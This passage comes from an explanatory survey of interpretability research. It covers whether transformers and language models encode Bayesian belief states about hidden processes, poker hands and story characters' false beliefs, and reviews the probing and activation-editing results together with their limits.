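A process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit avoids this problem. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence began. After "01", the next bit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the next bit could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and these are also equally likely. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10".

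A network that kept only its prediction for the next bit would treat the two cases alike, as the uniform model did with Connect-4 boards. If a network distinguishes them, it has stored information that the current prediction doesn't require, so a copy of its output can't explain the result.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the decoded belief states matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

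They could decode these belief states only from the activations of all layers together. The last layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next bit. This is another reason not to judge a network by its last layer alone. But combining the layers also gives the probe far more inputs than there are belief states. If the activations form 36 separate clusters, a linear map with that many inputs may be able to arrange them in almost any pattern. Testing the probe on belief states left out of the fit, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, would show how much of the geometry comes from the network rather than the probe.

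*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a more direct test of updating. The decoded states must reproduce how the process moves between states in held-out data, and editing them must change predictions in the expected way.

### Adding up corrections

Bayes' rule works through the letters one at a time, whereas attention reads all earlier letters at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers handle this on various versions of Mess3. They found that attention roughly computes

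belief ≈ π + Σₛ [Pr(current state | letter s) − π]

where π is the belief state before any letters. Each bracket is the correction that one letter would justify if it were the only one the observer had seen. Corrections shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

In the example, x is 0.05 and the factor is 0.85. The letter B by itself changes the three probabilities by −0.258, +0.517 and −0.258, and the earlier A changes them by +0.439, −0.220 and −0.220. Adding both to 1/3 gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, but the correct values are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The results still sum to one, but state 3 has a negative probability because the formula treats the letters as separate pieces of evidence and subtracts too much.

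These figures illustrate the formula and are not measured activations. Piotrowski and colleagues found a close match after the attention step when states emitted their own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and a looser match outside that range. The neurons after attention then transform the rough sum into nearly the correct geometry. The study has no formula for this second step.

The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough to learn the correct geometry when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a letter's correction changes sign with each step, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with a single head learned a distorted geometry, and networks with two heads learned the correct one.

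These networks arrive at nearly the same answer as Bayes' rule without applying it letter by letter, much as Othello-GPT improves a rough board from layer to layer. Decoded belief states can therefore be consistent with the update rule even though the network never carries out the update.

### Several hidden processes at once

A belief state assigns a probability to every combination of hidden conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied hidden processes that respond to one another's symbols in *Beliefs in feedback*. They call these processes agents, but the beliefs are an observer's probabilities about each agent's hidden state, not anything the agent takes to be true.

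They prove that if two such processes start out independent and the observer sees all their symbols, the joint belief state is always the product of two separate ones, so an observer can track each process separately without losing information. For three processes in one of their experiments, this reduces the number of dimensions from 728 to 24. The trained transformers used about as many dimensions as separate tracking needs, and in an experiment with two processes, linear probes decoded each belief state with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one process's belief state with one from another sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new ones. Such edits did not work for every process they tried.

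Tracking each process separately is no longer enough if some symbols are hidden. Suppose two hidden switches are always in the same position, and each is on with probability 0.5. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 25% chance that both are on, but the correct figure is 50%. Multiplying the outputs of two perfectly accurate probes can therefore give the wrong joint distribution. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one process's symbols, the number of dimensions needed in theory rose from 8 to about 22, and the number the transformers used rose from 16 to 27 on average.

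### Language models that read a hidden process

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. Each model read 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes and had to infer the pattern from the letters alone. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions decoded the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

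For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the correct next-letter probabilities did. As the theory predicts, this was not true for Mess3. But much of the score could come from simpler features. When the models were given sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, probes could still recover much of the belief state that the full process would have implied, except in one family. In a typical case, the main model's predictions were also only about as good as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

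The researchers then replaced the belief states at the last ten positions with those from a different sequence. The predictions matched the new belief states even when the earlier letters could not have produced them. As with the unreachable Othello boards, the later layers use the state they receive whether or not it is consistent with the earlier input. But changing a belief state usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, so the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities.

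Evidence from ordinary text is much thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for groups of features arranged like a belief state, where each corner represents certainty about one state. It warns that features covering different ranges of one ordinary variable can form the same shape. Both prediction and editing tests supported the belief-state interpretation for only one group.

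### Poker hands and hidden cards

Poker seems a natural next step from Othello because each player has to estimate what cards the others hold. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em and decoded two quantities from it.

The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. The player's own cards and those on the table determine the rank, so it involves no uncertainty. The nonlinear probe could also have computed the rank from the separate cards, rather than decoding a rank the network had already computed. Its strong performance on the network's first layer makes this more likely.

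The second was equity, an estimate of the player's chance of winning, when the network received only that player's private cards. A nonlinear probe's output correlated with the simulated value at 0.59, accounting for about 35% of the variation. Equity depends on what the opponents might hold, but the visible cards allow a fair estimate without any inference from the betting.

The study did not decode probabilities for the hidden cards, so it had no belief state to check for coherence. Its appendix describes such a belief state in theory and proposes editing it, but the study reports no edits.

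The rules of poker would provide strict checks on decoded probabilities. Each opponent holds two cards, so the probabilities that a given opponent holds each of the 52 cards must sum to two. Any card the player can see must have a probability of zero. With two cards in the player's hand and three on the table, the other 47 each have a probability of 2/47 if the betting reveals nothing. When a fourth card is dealt to the table, its probability must drop to zero and the probability of each remaining card must rise to 2/46. A probe that decodes only equity can't be checked this way because it doesn't give probabilities for individual cards.

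### Characters who miss a change

In stories, a character's belief should match the state of the world when the character last saw it. Suppose Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor should believe that the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap, and oat milk if she doesn't.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to the language model Mistral-7B. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right over 80% of the time.

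The second result is more impressive than the accuracies suggest. Let s be +1 if the statement names the new contents and −1 if it names the old ones, and let v be +1 if the character saw the change and −1 if not. The character believes the statement when

s × v = +1

As with black and white discs in Othello, a linear probe can't compute this product from s and v, so the model must already have combined them. But the probes classified each statement separately, so their accuracy doesn't show how often they decoded both the oat milk belief and the almond milk belief for Noor.

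Zhu and colleagues also shifted the models' activations towards "the character believes it, but it is false" and asked the models what the character believes. Each story had one version in which the character saw the change and one in which they did not. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Right if the character saw | Right if the character did not see | Right on both | Right on exactly one |
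|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, edited | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% |

The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has usually given the same answer to both. The edit made Mistral's answers depend more on what the character saw. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 27 points when the character missed the change, but the share of stories it got right in both versions barely changed. The edit mostly made DeepSeek favour the old contents, whether or not the character had seen the change.

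According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and others extended this work to more models. They found that the true state of the story remained easy to decode when they changed the wording of the prompt, but characters' beliefs were sensitive even to changes that should not matter.

### Looking up what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B answers questions about what story characters believe. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its failures.

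In one experiment, researchers copied the activations just before the answer from one story into another. The receiving story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its correct answer was coffee. The other story's correct answer was tea, the first drink it mentioned. Copying after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle layers must therefore hold the drink's position, first or second, and the model looks up the drink itself only later.

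A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookup. Changing the activations for this sentence in layers 10 to 23 could switch the answer from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen. After layer 31, the same change worked only when made at the question and answer. As in the task with boxes, the model seems to assemble the answer when it reaches the question, without first completing a table of who believes what. These stories mostly test whether the model recognizes ignorance, because a character who saw nothing has no old belief to keep.

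The model may not need a mechanism specific to minds. A photograph taken before an object moves also still shows the old location, and a copy of a list in a computer program keeps its old contents after the original changes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how Qwen2.5-14B handles beliefs, photographs and copied lists. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured how far the answer shifted. The heads that signalled a difference between the record and the current state were largely the same in each case. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

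Directions taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from the belief stories did. Transfer in other combinations was weaker. On code, for example, the belief directions had 36% of the effect of the code directions. Later attention heads then found the answer, and adding the signal for a difference moved their attention from the current location to the old one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly reports that models use the same mechanism for beliefs about other people's beliefs as for simple beliefs.

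A signal that separates an object's old location from its current one is enough when the object moves once. If a key moves twice and Ruth leaves after the first move, the model has to identify which of the two old locations Ruth saw last. Sahin and colleagues cite tests by Sclar and others in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in varying combinations. On stories chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o answered correctly 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never did. Both are well behind current models.
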